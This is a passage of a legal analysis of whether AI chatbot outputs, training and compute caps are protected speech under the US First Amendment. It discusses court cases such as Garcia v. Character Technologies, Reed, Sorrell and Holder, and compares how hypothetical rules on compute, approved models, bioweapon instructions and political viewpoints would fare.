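The haiku still does not defeat the narrower argument about tools, because courts protect filming even though it is not yet speech either. Salib accepts that models can be useful tools for speakers. He disagrees with Volokh and colleagues mainly about how much protection follows. They would protect AI programs as fully as the internet, whereas he would apply intermediate scrutiny, as courts have done with loudspeakers and television cables.

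### The user as a reader

Volokh and colleagues consider the reader's claim the strongest, and it is also the one Barthold puts first. It has two premises:

1. People have a First Amendment right to receive information and ideas, even from a source that has no right to speak.
2. A model's output can inform or persuade a reader as other texts do.

A law that suppresses the output therefore restricts the reader, whoever or whatever wrote it.

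The main precedent for the first premise is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted an issue of the *Peking Review* and objected to the card. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement as a limit on the addressee's First Amendment rights, and did not need to decide whether a foreign government had any. Volokh and colleagues similarly argue that banning Machiavelli would violate his readers' rights, even though courts sometimes say that the dead have no constitutional rights.

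Atkinson and colleagues deny that the right extends this far. They argue that speech requires a human being who intends to communicate, and that without speech, listeners have nothing to claim a right to. In their analogy, a city that removes a rock censors no one, even if a visitor finds deep meaning in its shape. They also describe models as parrots that predict words without understanding them. Salib, who agrees with them about the developer, answers that tests of modern models have disproved the strongest version of that claim. The rock analogy is also weak because companies build chatbots to give people readable answers, whereas no one made the rock to communicate.

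Salib makes the better objection. He accepts that readers have an interest in AI outputs but argues that this interest supports only weak protection when the speaker has no rights. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Americans who had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak lost their case, although the law used to exclude him singled out a political doctrine. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners, requiring only a substantial reason. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. He concludes that the government should be able to restrict AI outputs for any legitimate and genuine reason.

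That reading of *Lamont* is possible but strained, because the Court relied expressly on the addressee's rights. Salib's precedents come from border control and prisons, where judges usually defer to officials. On immigration, he answers that in 1945 the Court gave strong protection to a foreign union organiser whom the government wanted to deport. Unlike the Belgian, the organiser lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. This helps Salib, but it does not show that courts would defer as much to officials about what an American may read at home. Barthold concedes that the Belgian's case is "a wash" for readers.

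### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In the first case to test these theories, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app developed by Character Technologies, including one that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia accused Google of helping to develop the app. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' outputs.

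Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let the case proceed in May 2025. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reports that she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its app with other media that courts protect, but in her view it had not explained the resemblance and had failed "to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Courthouse News quotes her. She also drew on Barrett's question about human choice, according to Thayer.

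The judge declined to dismiss the lawsuit at an early stage and left the company free to raise its speech argument again. Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that she had said large language models "are not speech". A trial judge's order also does not bind other courts. The two parts of her reasoning are hard to reconcile, because a right to receive speech does little to help the company until someone decides whether the outputs are speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the First Amendment discussion weird and the judge clearly uncomfortable with the subject.

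The free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such an order immediately. FIRE filed a brief arguing that the judge had broken with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Because the case settled, the order remains a trial judge's provisional view. The suit against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting could produce a fuller ruling on the same defence.

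### A poem, a medical answer and a bank transfer

To compare the theories, suppose a user asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about her state's governor. The developer had no message about the governor, so its First Amendment claim is weak. The user's claim is stronger, especially if she supplied the jokes, and she can also assert an interest in reading the poem. Salib would give her only the lesser protection for tools or listening until she publishes it. Atkinson and colleagues would protect almost no output unless the developer had directed the model to produce it, because they think a prompt gives the user too little control over the text.

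A user who asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together is seeking information, not expressing anything, so protection for the answer depends almost entirely on her right to receive information. That right is least useful to her when the answer is false. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) expects existing exceptions to free speech, such as defamation, to apply to AI. Defamation law usually asks what a speaker knew or should have known, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts when a model wrote the statement. Salib argues that false outputs should be easy to regulate because falsehoods do little to help listeners find the truth.

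Suppose a user gives a model access to her bank account. The model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks through other software, and sends the bank's computer a line of text ordering a $500 transfer. Nobody reads the line, and it expresses no opinion. It resembles the commands to a machine that the Second Circuit refused to protect in *Corley*. A report the agent writes for the user about the payment would be different, because she is meant to read it.

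A court may still hold a person responsible for what an agent does. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a person, rather than an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, Techdirt reports. But being responsible for an act does not make it speech. If the $500 were a campaign donation, the donor could claim protection for giving it, just as she could if she had written a cheque.

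### What the theories imply for Rules C and D

The table shows how each theory would affect Rule C, on instructions for biological weapons, and Rule D, on a named political opinion.

| Theory | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection through developers or users (Volokh and colleagues, Barthold) | Strict scrutiny, unless the instructions are unprotected speech | Almost certain to fail |
| Outputs as tools for human speakers (Salib) | Intermediate scrutiny, which he expects safety rules to pass | Likely to fail, because the state's objection is to the opinion |
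| Readers' interest alone (Salib) | Valid if the government has a legitimate and genuine reason | Uncertain |
| No speech, and little or no right to receive it (Atkinson and colleagues) | Probably rational-basis review | Probably rational-basis review |

Sunstein would reach the same result as the first row on Rule D, but he would rely on the rights of readers. Thayer is closer to the second row. He compares a chatbot to an interactive search engine and says it is no more a "modern public square" than a child's diary is. The diary comparison weakens his argument because the First Amendment protects diaries. Thayer still advises legislators to avoid content-based rules and to require user accounts, age checks and parental controls.

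Salib believes that effective safety laws depend on the choice among these theories. Developers cannot control outputs precisely, so he thinks a law against instructions for making the nerve agent VX would need a buffer zone, which might include instructions for making tear gas or rat poison. Strict scrutiny leaves little room for such a buffer. The test for speech that incites violence would be even harder to meet, because the government must show that the speech was directed to producing imminent lawless action. A model may give a dangerous answer that nobody intended.

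His worry is reasonable and gives legislators a reason to want his conclusion, but it does not give judges a legal reason to adopt it. It also applies only to laws that require someone to identify dangerous outputs, for example by deciding whether a recipe for rat poison is too close to one for VX. Rule A, the compute cap, does not require such decisions.

The main drawback of denying that outputs are speech is that a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor, as Rule D does. Barthold warns that the state could also dictate what chatbots must say. Salib, however, thinks a rule against particular viewpoints might be unconstitutional even if only readers' interests were at stake. A court could therefore use his argument to uphold Rule C and strike down Rule D, but it could hardly use that of Atkinson and colleagues to do so.

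### Whether protection extends back to training

If a court holds that outputs are speech, a developer might argue that the First Amendment must also protect the training that makes them possible. Volokh and colleagues see the danger in this kind of reasoning. Training choices influence a model's outputs, but a company also influences its speech when it hires and fires employees or saves money to spend on speech. They write that the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of those actions.

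Salib distinguishes a model's outputs from the acts that shape them. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce more of the answers the raters prefer. A rater may be expressing a view about which ideas are good, or may be acting like a factory inspector rejecting a faulty brake shoe. Salib prefers the second description, though he does not defend it at length. He adds that some of the work of producing an AI system is surely protected speech, but much of it surely is not.

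The reader's claim is also weaker at this stage. Salib points out that the government may punish officials who leak secrets, even though newspapers lose stories they would have printed. Barthold relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court refused to let Los Angeles hold a bookseller responsible for obscene books even if he did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that this would also burden the public, because the seller would stock fewer books. That argument works well against a law that makes developers nervous about particular subjects, but less well against a limit on computation, because the ordinance in *Smith* penalised sellers for what their books contained.

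The same distinction applies to developers. A law forbidding them to train models on socialist writings would override their choice of content and would probably keep ideas from readers. Rule A would let a developer train on any texts, using up to 10^26 operations. To bring a speech claim against the cap, the developer would have to show that it could not express the same thing with a smaller model.

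## Telling content-neutral rules from content-based ones

If a court finds that a law on AI models burdens protected speech, the next dispute is usually whether the law is content-based. Judges first read the law's text and then look at the reasons for it, and either can make the law content-based.

### What the text singles out

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a dispute about church signs. Gilbert, Arizona, sorted outdoor signs into categories and set different limits for each. An "ideological" sign could cover 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A political sign could be larger in some places but had to come down within 15 days after the election. A sign directing people to an event run by a church or other non-profit could cover only six square feet and go up no more than 12 hours beforehand. A small church with no building put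 up signs on Saturdays for its Sunday services, and the town cited it twice for breaking the rules.

The appeals court upheld the code because the town did not object to the church's message. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a law is content-based on its face if it applies to speech because of the topic or message, and that good motives do not make such a law content-neutral, since later officials might use it against speech they dislike. A law that defines speech by its "function or purpose" is also content-based, such as Gilbert's category for signs designed to influence an election. The town could still regulate size, building materials and lighting. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a concurrence that it could also limit the number of signs per mile of road.

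Some lower courts took *Reed* to mean that a law is content-based whenever an official has to read the speech to apply it. One of them struck down a rule in Austin, Texas, against converting billboards to digital displays if the billboards advertised something located elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022). An inspector must read a billboard to learn whether it advertises the restaurant next to it or one ten miles away, but the same rule applies to restaurants, churches and candidates. The Court compared this to limits on where people may ask for money, which an officer can enforce only by listening to them. It also warned that a law is still content-based if it substitutes a "function or purpose" that serves as a proxy for an obvious subject.

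Five Justices joined that opinion. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, would have treated Austin's rule as content-based. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the majority narrowed the definition of content discrimination, "though likely only a bit".

### What the purpose can change

A law with neutral text still counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what speakers say, or passed it because it disagreed with their message. The Supreme Court gave the example of a government that wants to prevent a coming demonstration and so requires two years' notice for every parade. That law would be unconstitutional even though its text treats all marchers alike.

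In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Renton v. Playtime Theatres, Inc.* (1986), the law's purpose helped the government. The city of Renton barred cinemas that specialised in sexually explicit films from opening within 1,000 feet of homes, churches, parks or schools. Although the ordinance singled out those cinemas by what they showed, the Court treated it as content-neutral because the city's main concern was their "secondary effects" on the surrounding area, such as crime and falling property values.

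A legislature worried about AI would have a weak argument if it claimed, in the same way, to object to what people do after reading a model's answer and not to the answer itself. *Renton* approved the approach "at least" for businesses selling sexually explicit material, and the approach is hard to reconcile with the later holding in *Reed* that a law with a content-based text remains content-based even if its purpose is good. The effects also differ in kind, because a recipe for a nerve agent does harm only if someone follows it, whereas a cinema may attract crime whatever its customers think of the film. Under the leading opinion in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a case about protest signs near embassies, listeners' reactions to speech are not secondary effects.

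Justice Anthony Kennedy identified a further limit in *City of Los Angeles v. Alameda Books* (2002), another U.S. Supreme Court case about adult businesses. He reasoned that the milder test makes sense only because zoning may reduce side effects without substantially reducing speech. A ban on a kind of answer makes that answer unavailable, unlike a zoning rule that only moves a cinema across town.

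Some laws control who may have the materials for expressing a message without forbidding the message itself. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Vermont law on pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. Pharmacies sold the records to data firms, whose reports helped drug companies' sales staff tailor their visits to doctors. Vermont barred the use of the records for marketing unless the doctor agreed, but let researchers and others use them. The state called the law a commercial regulation, and an appeals court reviewing a similar law had said that such records deserved no more First Amendment protection than beef jerky.

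The Supreme Court held that Vermont's law was based on both content and speaker because it disfavoured marketing and the companies that did it. The legislature had made this easier to prove by declaring that the goals of marketing often conflicted with those of the state. The Court did not need to decide whether the records were speech. It compared the law to one that forbids trade magazines to buy ink. Similarly, a state that let every business except news publishers buy advanced chips could not defend the law by arguing that chips are not speech.

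A law that singles out a speaker can still be constitutional. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a statute that named TikTok and would in effect ban it in the United States unless its Chinese parent company gave up control. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the app had a "special characteristic" unrelated to its videos: a foreign adversary could use its control over the app to collect data on 170 million American users.

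### Where Rules A to D fall

Rule A, the compute cap, is content-neutral on its face. It limits training operations and chip counts, much as a sign ordinance might limit the size of signs and the number per mile. An inspector could enforce it from purchase records and computer logs without reading any model's output. It would become content-based only if the legislature adopted it because of the content of model outputs.

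Rule B, the approved-model list, also starts from a neutral threshold, but whether it is content-neutral depends on what the agency tests. A check on whether thieves could steal the weights is neutral, but if the agency grades a model's answers, it may be regulating content. If the statute leaves the choice of tests open, a court may be unable to classify the rule until the agency chooses them.

Rule C is content-based on its face because it forbids outputs on a particular subject, instructions for making biological weapons. A good reason for the rule does not change that classification. The rule is not viewpoint-based, because it would forbid the instructions even if they came with a condemnation of such weapons.

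Rule D is viewpoint-based because it forbids a model to promote one political opinion but allows it to promote the opposite one. If a state tried to avoid this by forbidding models to discuss the subject at all, the rule would still be content-based, and Sunstein would treat it as viewpoint-based if its real aim was to silence one side.

### A rule that names language models

Suppose a legislature caps compute for language models but not for models that play chess or predict how proteins fold. Michel Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny because the models are themselves "pure speech".

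He begins by separating a model's algorithms, which are instructions to a computer, from its weights, which he classes as data. He would give most algorithms only the weaker protection that courts give to instructions. He assumes that the weights of a protein model or a model of the board game Go get the same protection as any scientific data. In his view, a language model's weights are different because they encode a large body of human speech that people selected and arranged. Relying on *Moody*, he concludes that a language model deserves at least as much protection as the texts and editorial choices that went into it.

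Paradis also answers the objection from Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein that no human writes or can read the weights. He replies that nobody can read the marks on a CD-ROM either, and that a digital image is unintelligible until software decodes it. He adds that the weights reflect a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained on MSNBC. The disc comparison is only partly convincing, because software can recover the original text from a disc, while a model, as he concedes, is not meant to produce a faithful copy.

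Even if Paradis is right that model weights are speech, limits on them would not necessarily face strict scrutiny. The signs in Gilbert were speech, and the Supreme Court still said the town could regulate their size under a milder test. Paradis compares a law on a model's size to a law on an image's resolution or the tone of a piece of music, and he assumes those laws would face strict scrutiny. *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) suggests otherwise. In that case, the city required performers at a venue it owned to use its sound equipment, and the Court treated the rule as content-neutral even though the equipment affected how the music sounded. His argument is much stronger against a law on the composition of training data. A ban on training models with Fox News transcripts would be content-based, and probably viewpoint-based.

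In The Regulatory Review, Straub reads "content" in the Court's 1972 sentence as broader than subject matter. But in *Reed* the Court quoted the same sentence and then defined a content-based law by topic, idea or message. Language is not a topic, idea or message, and a cap on language models applies whether a model writes about tax, football or God. The Court drew a similar line in *Reed* when it explained that a ban on using sound trucks only for political speech would be content-based.

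The legislature would still have to explain why it chose language models, and the classification depends on that explanation. It might say that language models can write malicious code and break into other people's computers, which a chess program cannot do. That is a special characteristic of the kind the Court accepted in *TikTok*. If the stated aim is to prevent biological weapons, the omission of protein models is much harder to explain, since a model that designs proteins may also be useful to a weapon-maker. A judge might suspect that lawmakers were worried about the content of language models' output. The legislature can avoid the problem by leaving out the word "language". Chess and protein models have generally used far less than 10^26 operations, so a plain compute threshold would rarely reach them anyway.

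### A rule triggered by a dangerous-capability test

Compute only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is, so a legislature may prefer to restrict models that show a particular dangerous ability. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, partly targeted models that could have "hazardous capabilities", as Paradis notes. Suppose that under Rule B the agency refuses to list any model that correctly answers more than 80% of a set of questions about growing and spreading pathogens. The graders have to read the model's answers, but the agency is concerned with what a reader could do with them.

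After *City of Austin*, a rule on model outputs can be content-neutral even if someone must read the answers to apply it. Sunstein makes a similar point about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. Nobody can identify one without looking at it, but he would treat a ban on them as content-neutral because it depends on how a video was made, not on what it conveys. Justice Stephen Breyer went further in his *City of Austin* concurrence. He noted that many ordinary laws depend on the content of speech, including rules for prescription labels, workplace safety warnings and signs at petting zoos, and he wanted courts to treat content discrimination as a rule of thumb. No other Justice joined him, and he has since retired.

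The pathogen test is harder to defend than Austin's billboard rule. An Austin inspector reads a sign only to find out where the advertised thing is, while the grader reads an answer to judge whether it explains a particular subject correctly, and the result determines how the model is treated. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a 2014 formula under which a law is content-based if officials must examine the content of a message to decide whether a violation has occurred. *City of Austin* limits that formula, but the rule in that case applied regardless of the message's subject. Defining a "dangerous capability" as skill at explaining pathogens seems to use function as a proxy for subject.

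The agency could reasonably reply that it is only using the answers as evidence about a product, much as a prosecutor may use a defendant's words as evidence of intent. But this argument does not go far enough, because the agency fears that the released model will produce more text like the text it graded.

Whether a rule is content-neutral therefore depends largely on whether the danger requires a person to learn something from the output. In a different test, the agency could connect a model to a copy of a company's network and check whether it can reach a protected file. The result would appear in the computer's logs, so nobody would have to judge an explanation. The text the model produces along the way would consist of commands to machines. A rule based on this test would restrict the model because of what it can make a computer do, and the Second Circuit treated that kind of restriction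 as content-neutral in *Corley*.

The pathogen test lacks that advantage because the feared harm occurs only if someone reads the model's output and acts on it. If a developer can pass the test by training the model to decline questions about pathogens, the test has the same effect as Rule C, and a court would probably call it content-based. The government has a somewhat stronger case if testers first remove the model's refusals and measure the underlying skill, because the rule then depends less on what the model tells the public, though the test still measures the ability to write accurately about a forbidden subject.

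### A compute cap with exemptions

Lawmakers often soften a strict rule by exempting uses they like. Suppose Rule A exempts models "for medical or educational purposes". This seemingly harmless exemption could be the part of the statute most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

The closest precedent concerns automated telephone calls. Congress had banned most such calls to mobile phones but made an exception for calls to collect debts owed to the government or guaranteed by it. Political consultants sued because they wanted to make automated calls too. In his 2020 opinion, reprinted in part in Congressional Digest's *Barr v. AAPC*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained that the exception made the restriction content-based because it favoured speech with one particular purpose. The Court voted seven to two to remove the exception and keep the ban, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's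 *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*, so the ban still applied to the consultants.

A developer challenging the cap could end up in the same position. It might prove that the medical exemption is unconstitutional, and the court might then strike out only the exemption and apply the cap to medical models as well. But a court normally asks whether the legislature would have wanted the rest of the statute without the invalid part. If the cap passed only because hospitals and universities secured their exemption, the court could strike down the whole cap.

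The government might answer that automated calls are speech and computation is not. *Sorrell* weakens that answer, because the Court reasoned that Vermont would lose even if pharmacy records were a mere commodity. A developer could argue that a state which allows unlimited computation for models that write about medicine, but not for models that write about politics, is like one that rations ink by subject. If a court agreed, the exemption would subject the cap to close scrutiny that it might otherwise have avoided.

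The statute in *TikTok* had a similar exclusion, for apps whose main purpose was to let users post reviews of products, businesses or travel. TikTok argued that this made the law content-based. The Supreme Court did not decide the point, because Congress had named TikTok separately and the exclusion made no difference to it. Developers subject to a general compute cap with such an exclusion would not face that obstacle, since each could argue that it would be exempt if its model dealt with a favoured subject.

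Whether an exemption is content-based depends on what an official must know to apply it. It is content-based if she must ask whether the model's text is about medicine, but not if she asks only whether the model controls an insulin pump, because that question concerns a machine's function rather than anyone's choice of subject. An exemption for universities as institutions falls in between because it favours certain speakers, and under *Reed* such a preference calls for strict scrutiny when it reflects a preference for content. A university exemption is therefore easier to defend if lawmakers grant it because universities' computers are secure than if they grant it because they trust what a university's model would say.

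Not every exception creates a First Amendment problem. In *Sorrell*, the Court suggested that a privacy law allowing disclosure in only "a few narrow and well-justified circumstances" would have presented a very different case. Vermont's law ran into difficulty because it let almost everyone except drug marketers use the records.

### A threshold chosen because large models persuade people

Finally, suppose a legislature enacts Rule A without exemptions and explains in the preamble that larger models are too good at changing people's minds. The rule's text is as neutral as before, so any argument that it is content-based must rest on the legislature's purpose.

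Vermont gave nearly the same reason in *Sorrell*, arguing that sales staff with access to prescription records had too much influence over doctors' decisions. The Supreme Court answered that marketing can influence doctors only by persuading them, and that the fear of persuasion "provides no lawful basis for quieting" speech. A cap justified by the same fear would probably count as content-based.

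A city may limit a loudspeaker's volume whatever the speaker is saying, because loud noise disturbs even people who cannot understand the words. The government could not defend a limit on a model's influence in the same way, even if it objected to no particular opinion, because an argument persuades only through its message. Other concerns about the same models would be easier to defend. A legislature might find that the models can flood a public agency with millions of automated comments, which is a problem of quantity. It might also cite the risk of deception. Vermont lost partly because it never claimed that its law would prevent false or misleading speech.

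Evidence of a law's purpose matters a great deal here, but courts give some of it more weight. In *Renton*, the Court repeated that it does not strike down an otherwise valid statute because of an alleged illicit motive, since the reasons that move one legislator may not move the others. A senator's speech about manipulative chatbots would therefore be weaker evidence against a law than similar language in a preamble that the whole legislature adopted. In *Sorrell*, the Court relied on findings that Vermont had enacted along with its law.

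Legislatures also often have several reasons for passing a law. In *TikTok*, the government defended the statute as a way to protect Americans' data and to stop China from secretly altering what users saw. TikTok argued that the second reason concerned content and required strict scrutiny. The Court declined to say which test applies to a law with mixed reasons. It upheld the statute because the record showed that Congress would have passed it for data protection alone.

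A compute cap adopted partly out of concern about persuasion could survive in the same way if the legislature would have set the same threshold without that concern. Expert testimony linking models above 10^26 operations to cyberattacks would help the government show this. The government would struggle if its only evidence for the threshold came from experiments on how often models changed voters' minds. A court could therefore find one state's cap content-neutral and another's content-based, even if their wording were identical.

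## Rules on what a model may say

If a model's outputs are covered speech, Rule C (no instructions for making biological weapons) and Rule D (no text promoting a named political opinion) are both content-based, so the government must justify them under strict scrutiny. The government carries the burden of proof throughout, so a challenger can win by pointing to something the government failed to show.

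### How strict scrutiny works in practice

The government must first prove a compelling interest. Preventing a deliberate epidemic is plainly compelling, but the government must also show that the speech it restricts contributes to the danger. It must then show that the rule is the least restrictive means, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Judges also check whether the rule is over-inclusive, forbidding speech that does not cause the harm, or under-inclusive, ignoring other speech that causes the same harm. Under-inclusiveness may suggest that the legislature disliked a particular speaker or message.

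In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale or rental of certain violent video games to children. The state's main evidence was psychological research in which children behaved slightly more aggressively just after playing, for instance by making louder noises. The Court objected that the studies found correlation, not causation, and that one of the researchers had reported similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. California did not restrict cartoons, and it let children have any of the games if a parent, aunt or uncle supplied them. The industry's voluntary rating system already kept many of these games from children. Because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, ambiguous evidence was not enough to justify the law.

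The government did much better in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A federal statute forbids anyone to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist organisations. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court agreed that the statute restricted this speech based on its content, because it covered advice that imparts a specific skill. It reviewed the law under a demanding standard but still upheld it by six votes to three. The majority accepted the government's judgement that even peaceful training could free a group's resources for violence, and did not require the kind of proof it would demand from California a year later.

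*Holder* is the best precedent for Rule C because it also concerned teaching a skill that might contribute to mass violence. But the Court stressed that the statute covered only speech directed to, or coordinated with, groups the speaker knew to be terrorist organisations, and that anyone could still praise those groups independently. A chatbot's answer to an anonymous student is neither directed to nor coordinated with a known terrorist group. The majority also deferred to Congress and the executive on foreign affairs and national security, and a state legislature could not expect the same deference.

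*Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) is more useful on under-inclusiveness. Florida forbids candidates for judge to ask for campaign money personally. Lanell Williams-Yulee signed a fundraising letter, and the state disciplined her. She pointed out that a candidate's committee could ask for the same money and the candidate could then send a thank-you note. The Court upheld the rule by five votes to four, reasoning that a state may tackle the worst part of a problem first and that narrow tailoring need not be perfect. Rule C's defenders could say the same about a law that restricts chatbots but not textbooks. But the case concerned judicial elections, and ten years later *Free Speech Coalition* described strict scrutiny in much harsher terms.

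### Whether weapon instructions are unprotected

The government could avoid strict scrutiny if instructions for making weapons fell within a category of unprotected speech. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to create such a category by weighing the value of a type of speech against its social costs. The government might use the same reasoning to argue that a recipe for a pathogen does too much harm, and has too little value, to deserve protection. Robert Stevens had sold videos of dogfights and received a 37-month sentence under a federal law against depictions of animal cruelty. The Court called the government's proposed test "startling and dangerous" and held that the unprotected categories are the ones the law has long recognised, such as fraud, defamation and incitement. It struck the statute down because it was broad enough to cover hunting magazines.

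*Stevens* allowed for historical categories of unprotected speech that no court has yet identified, but weapon instructions are a poor candidate. *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which contains recipes for explosives, has been on sale since 1971. The government would therefore have to fit weapon instructions into an existing category.

The incitement exception is a poor basis for restricting laboratory protocols that a model produces. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy only if it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A laboratory protocol does not urge anyone to do anything, and culturing a pathogen takes far longer than "imminent" allows.

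The exception for speech integral to criminal conduct fits better. If one member of a terrorist cell explains to another how to grow anthrax for an attack they have planned, the explanation is part of the crime, and the First Amendment doesn't protect it, just as it doesn't protect a robber's demand for money. It is harder to extend this exception from a known accomplice to a stranger.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar a suit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. James Perry had followed many of the book's instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland in 1993, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting him. The court treated the book as detailed assistance rather than advocacy, so *Brandenburg* did not protect it. The case later settled.

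But Paladin had conceded, to get an early ruling on the free-speech question, that it intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders. The Fourth Circuit warned that the First Amendment might well bar liability where a publisher could merely foresee misuse or knew that it was possible. An AI developer is unlikely to make the concession that Paladin did.

Congress built a similar limit into 18 U.S.C. 842(p), the 1999 federal statute on bomb-making instructions. It also covers weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, and carries up to 20 years in prison. A person commits the crime in one of two ways:

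- by teaching or distributing the information to anyone, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence
- by giving it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime

The Justice Department had advised Congress in 1997 that a ban without such a requirement would face serious First Amendment problems. The statute therefore shows what a relatively safe version of Rule C looks like and why such a version would do little about chatbots.

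### A developer who does not know the user

A developer trains a model once and then offers it to millions of strangers. It does not want any of them to build a weapon, so it lacks the intent that the first part of 842(p) requires. It may know from statistics that a few users are dangerous, but the second part requires knowledge about a particular person.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he plans to poison a reservoir, and the model explains how to make the toxin. An employee who read that message and gave the same reply would have committed the crime, but in this case no person read it. A model has no legal state of mind, and the law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees know. If a prosecutor argued that the company knew because the message was on its servers, that reasoning would make the company responsible for the contents of every conversation it stores.

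If the company's monitoring software flags the conversation, an employee reads it, and the company leaves the account open, the second part of 842(p) might apply to later answers. Deliberately avoiding knowledge of such conversations would not necessarily protect the company, because criminal law often treats wilful blindness as knowledge. But a law that made monitoring legally risky could encourage companies to monitor users less closely.

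A developer's general awareness that some people use its model for crime is unlikely to establish that it knowingly aided a particular crime. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack merely because they knew that the Islamic State used their services. The Court was interpreting a statute rather than the First Amendment, and a chatbot writes instructions itself instead of just hosting a user's post. Still, the decision shows that courts are reluctant to treat general knowledge about a service's users as knowledge of a specific crime.

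Recklessness is a possible middle course. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that a state may punish a threat if the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would find it threatening. A legislature could similarly penalise a developer that tested its model, found that it readily gave usable weapon instructions, and released it unchanged. That standard suits developers much better than 842(p) does, because it concerns the product they tested rather than a user they never met. The Court has not held that recklessness would be enough for weapon instructions.

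### Drafting Rule C

Three drafts show how much depends on the wording:

- **Virology draft:** no model may provide information about viruses, bacteria or toxins that can cause serious disease.
- **Assistance draft:** no model may provide information that could assist a person in making a biological weapon.
- **Protocol draft:** no developer may knowingly or recklessly offer the public a model that gives step-by-step instructions for producing, enhancing or spreading an agent on an official list. The ban does not apply to verified researchers or to a developer that uses reasonable safeguards.

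The virology draft would almost certainly fail because nearly all the speech it forbids has nothing to do with weapons. It would stop a nurse from asking how measles spreads and a voter from asking whether a local laboratory is safe. Even a challenger who had to attack the whole statute could show that its invalid applications far outnumber the valid ones.

The assistance draft is worded more narrowly but could still cover ordinary facts about fermentation, centrifuges or air filters, since these could help someone make a weapon. A developer could not tell where the ban ended. Courts strike down laws that are too vague for people to follow, and they are stricter about vagueness when a law restricts speech. A cautious company would block answers about large parts of biology. A court would probably hold that a less restrictive law was available.

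The protocol draft has a real chance of being upheld. Its list makes clear which agents are covered, and because it restricts only instructions, models could still discuss history, medicine and policy. The government would still have to prove that models add to the danger. It could ask volunteers without laboratory training to carry out harmless but comparable procedures, giving half of them a model and the other half only books and a search engine. If the groups did equally well, the government's evidence would be weak, like California's in *Brown*. A large difference would also help the government answer the charge that the rule is under-inclusive, because it would show that a model that diagnoses failed steps is more dangerous than a textbook.

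The challenger would then propose alternatives that restrict no speech. Congress could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or tighten control of laboratory samples. The government could reply that some agents come from natural sources, such as ricin from castor beans. Prosecuting the attacker afterwards is also a poor substitute when one attack could kill thousands. If the leading developers already refuse these requests voluntarily, the challenger would compare their refusals to the video-game ratings. The comparison is imperfect because a child who gets one violent game does little harm, while a single developer without safeguards could supply every would-be attacker.

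A federal protocol draft backed by good evidence could plausibly survive a First Amendment challenge. A state version would be weaker because *Holder* relied on deference to the national government. This prediction depends heavily on the safe harbour for reasonable safeguards. Without it, developers would have to refuse many lawful questions to avoid a single mistake. But the safe harbour also makes the rule less effective, because it lets some dangerous answers through without penalty.

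### Why Rule D almost certainly fails

A state that forbade models to promote the abolition of private property would have trouble with the first step of strict scrutiny, because a government has no legitimate interest in making an opinion less popular. Arguing that chatbots are unusually persuasive would not help, because Vermont lost with the same argument in *Sorrell*.

A state might claim a more respectable interest, such as protecting voters from deception or foreign propaganda. Rule D would fit those aims very badly, because it would forbid an honest argument for the named opinion and allow a dishonest one against it. A law against fraud, or against secretly selling a model's political answers to a foreign government, would address the harm more directly without taking sides.

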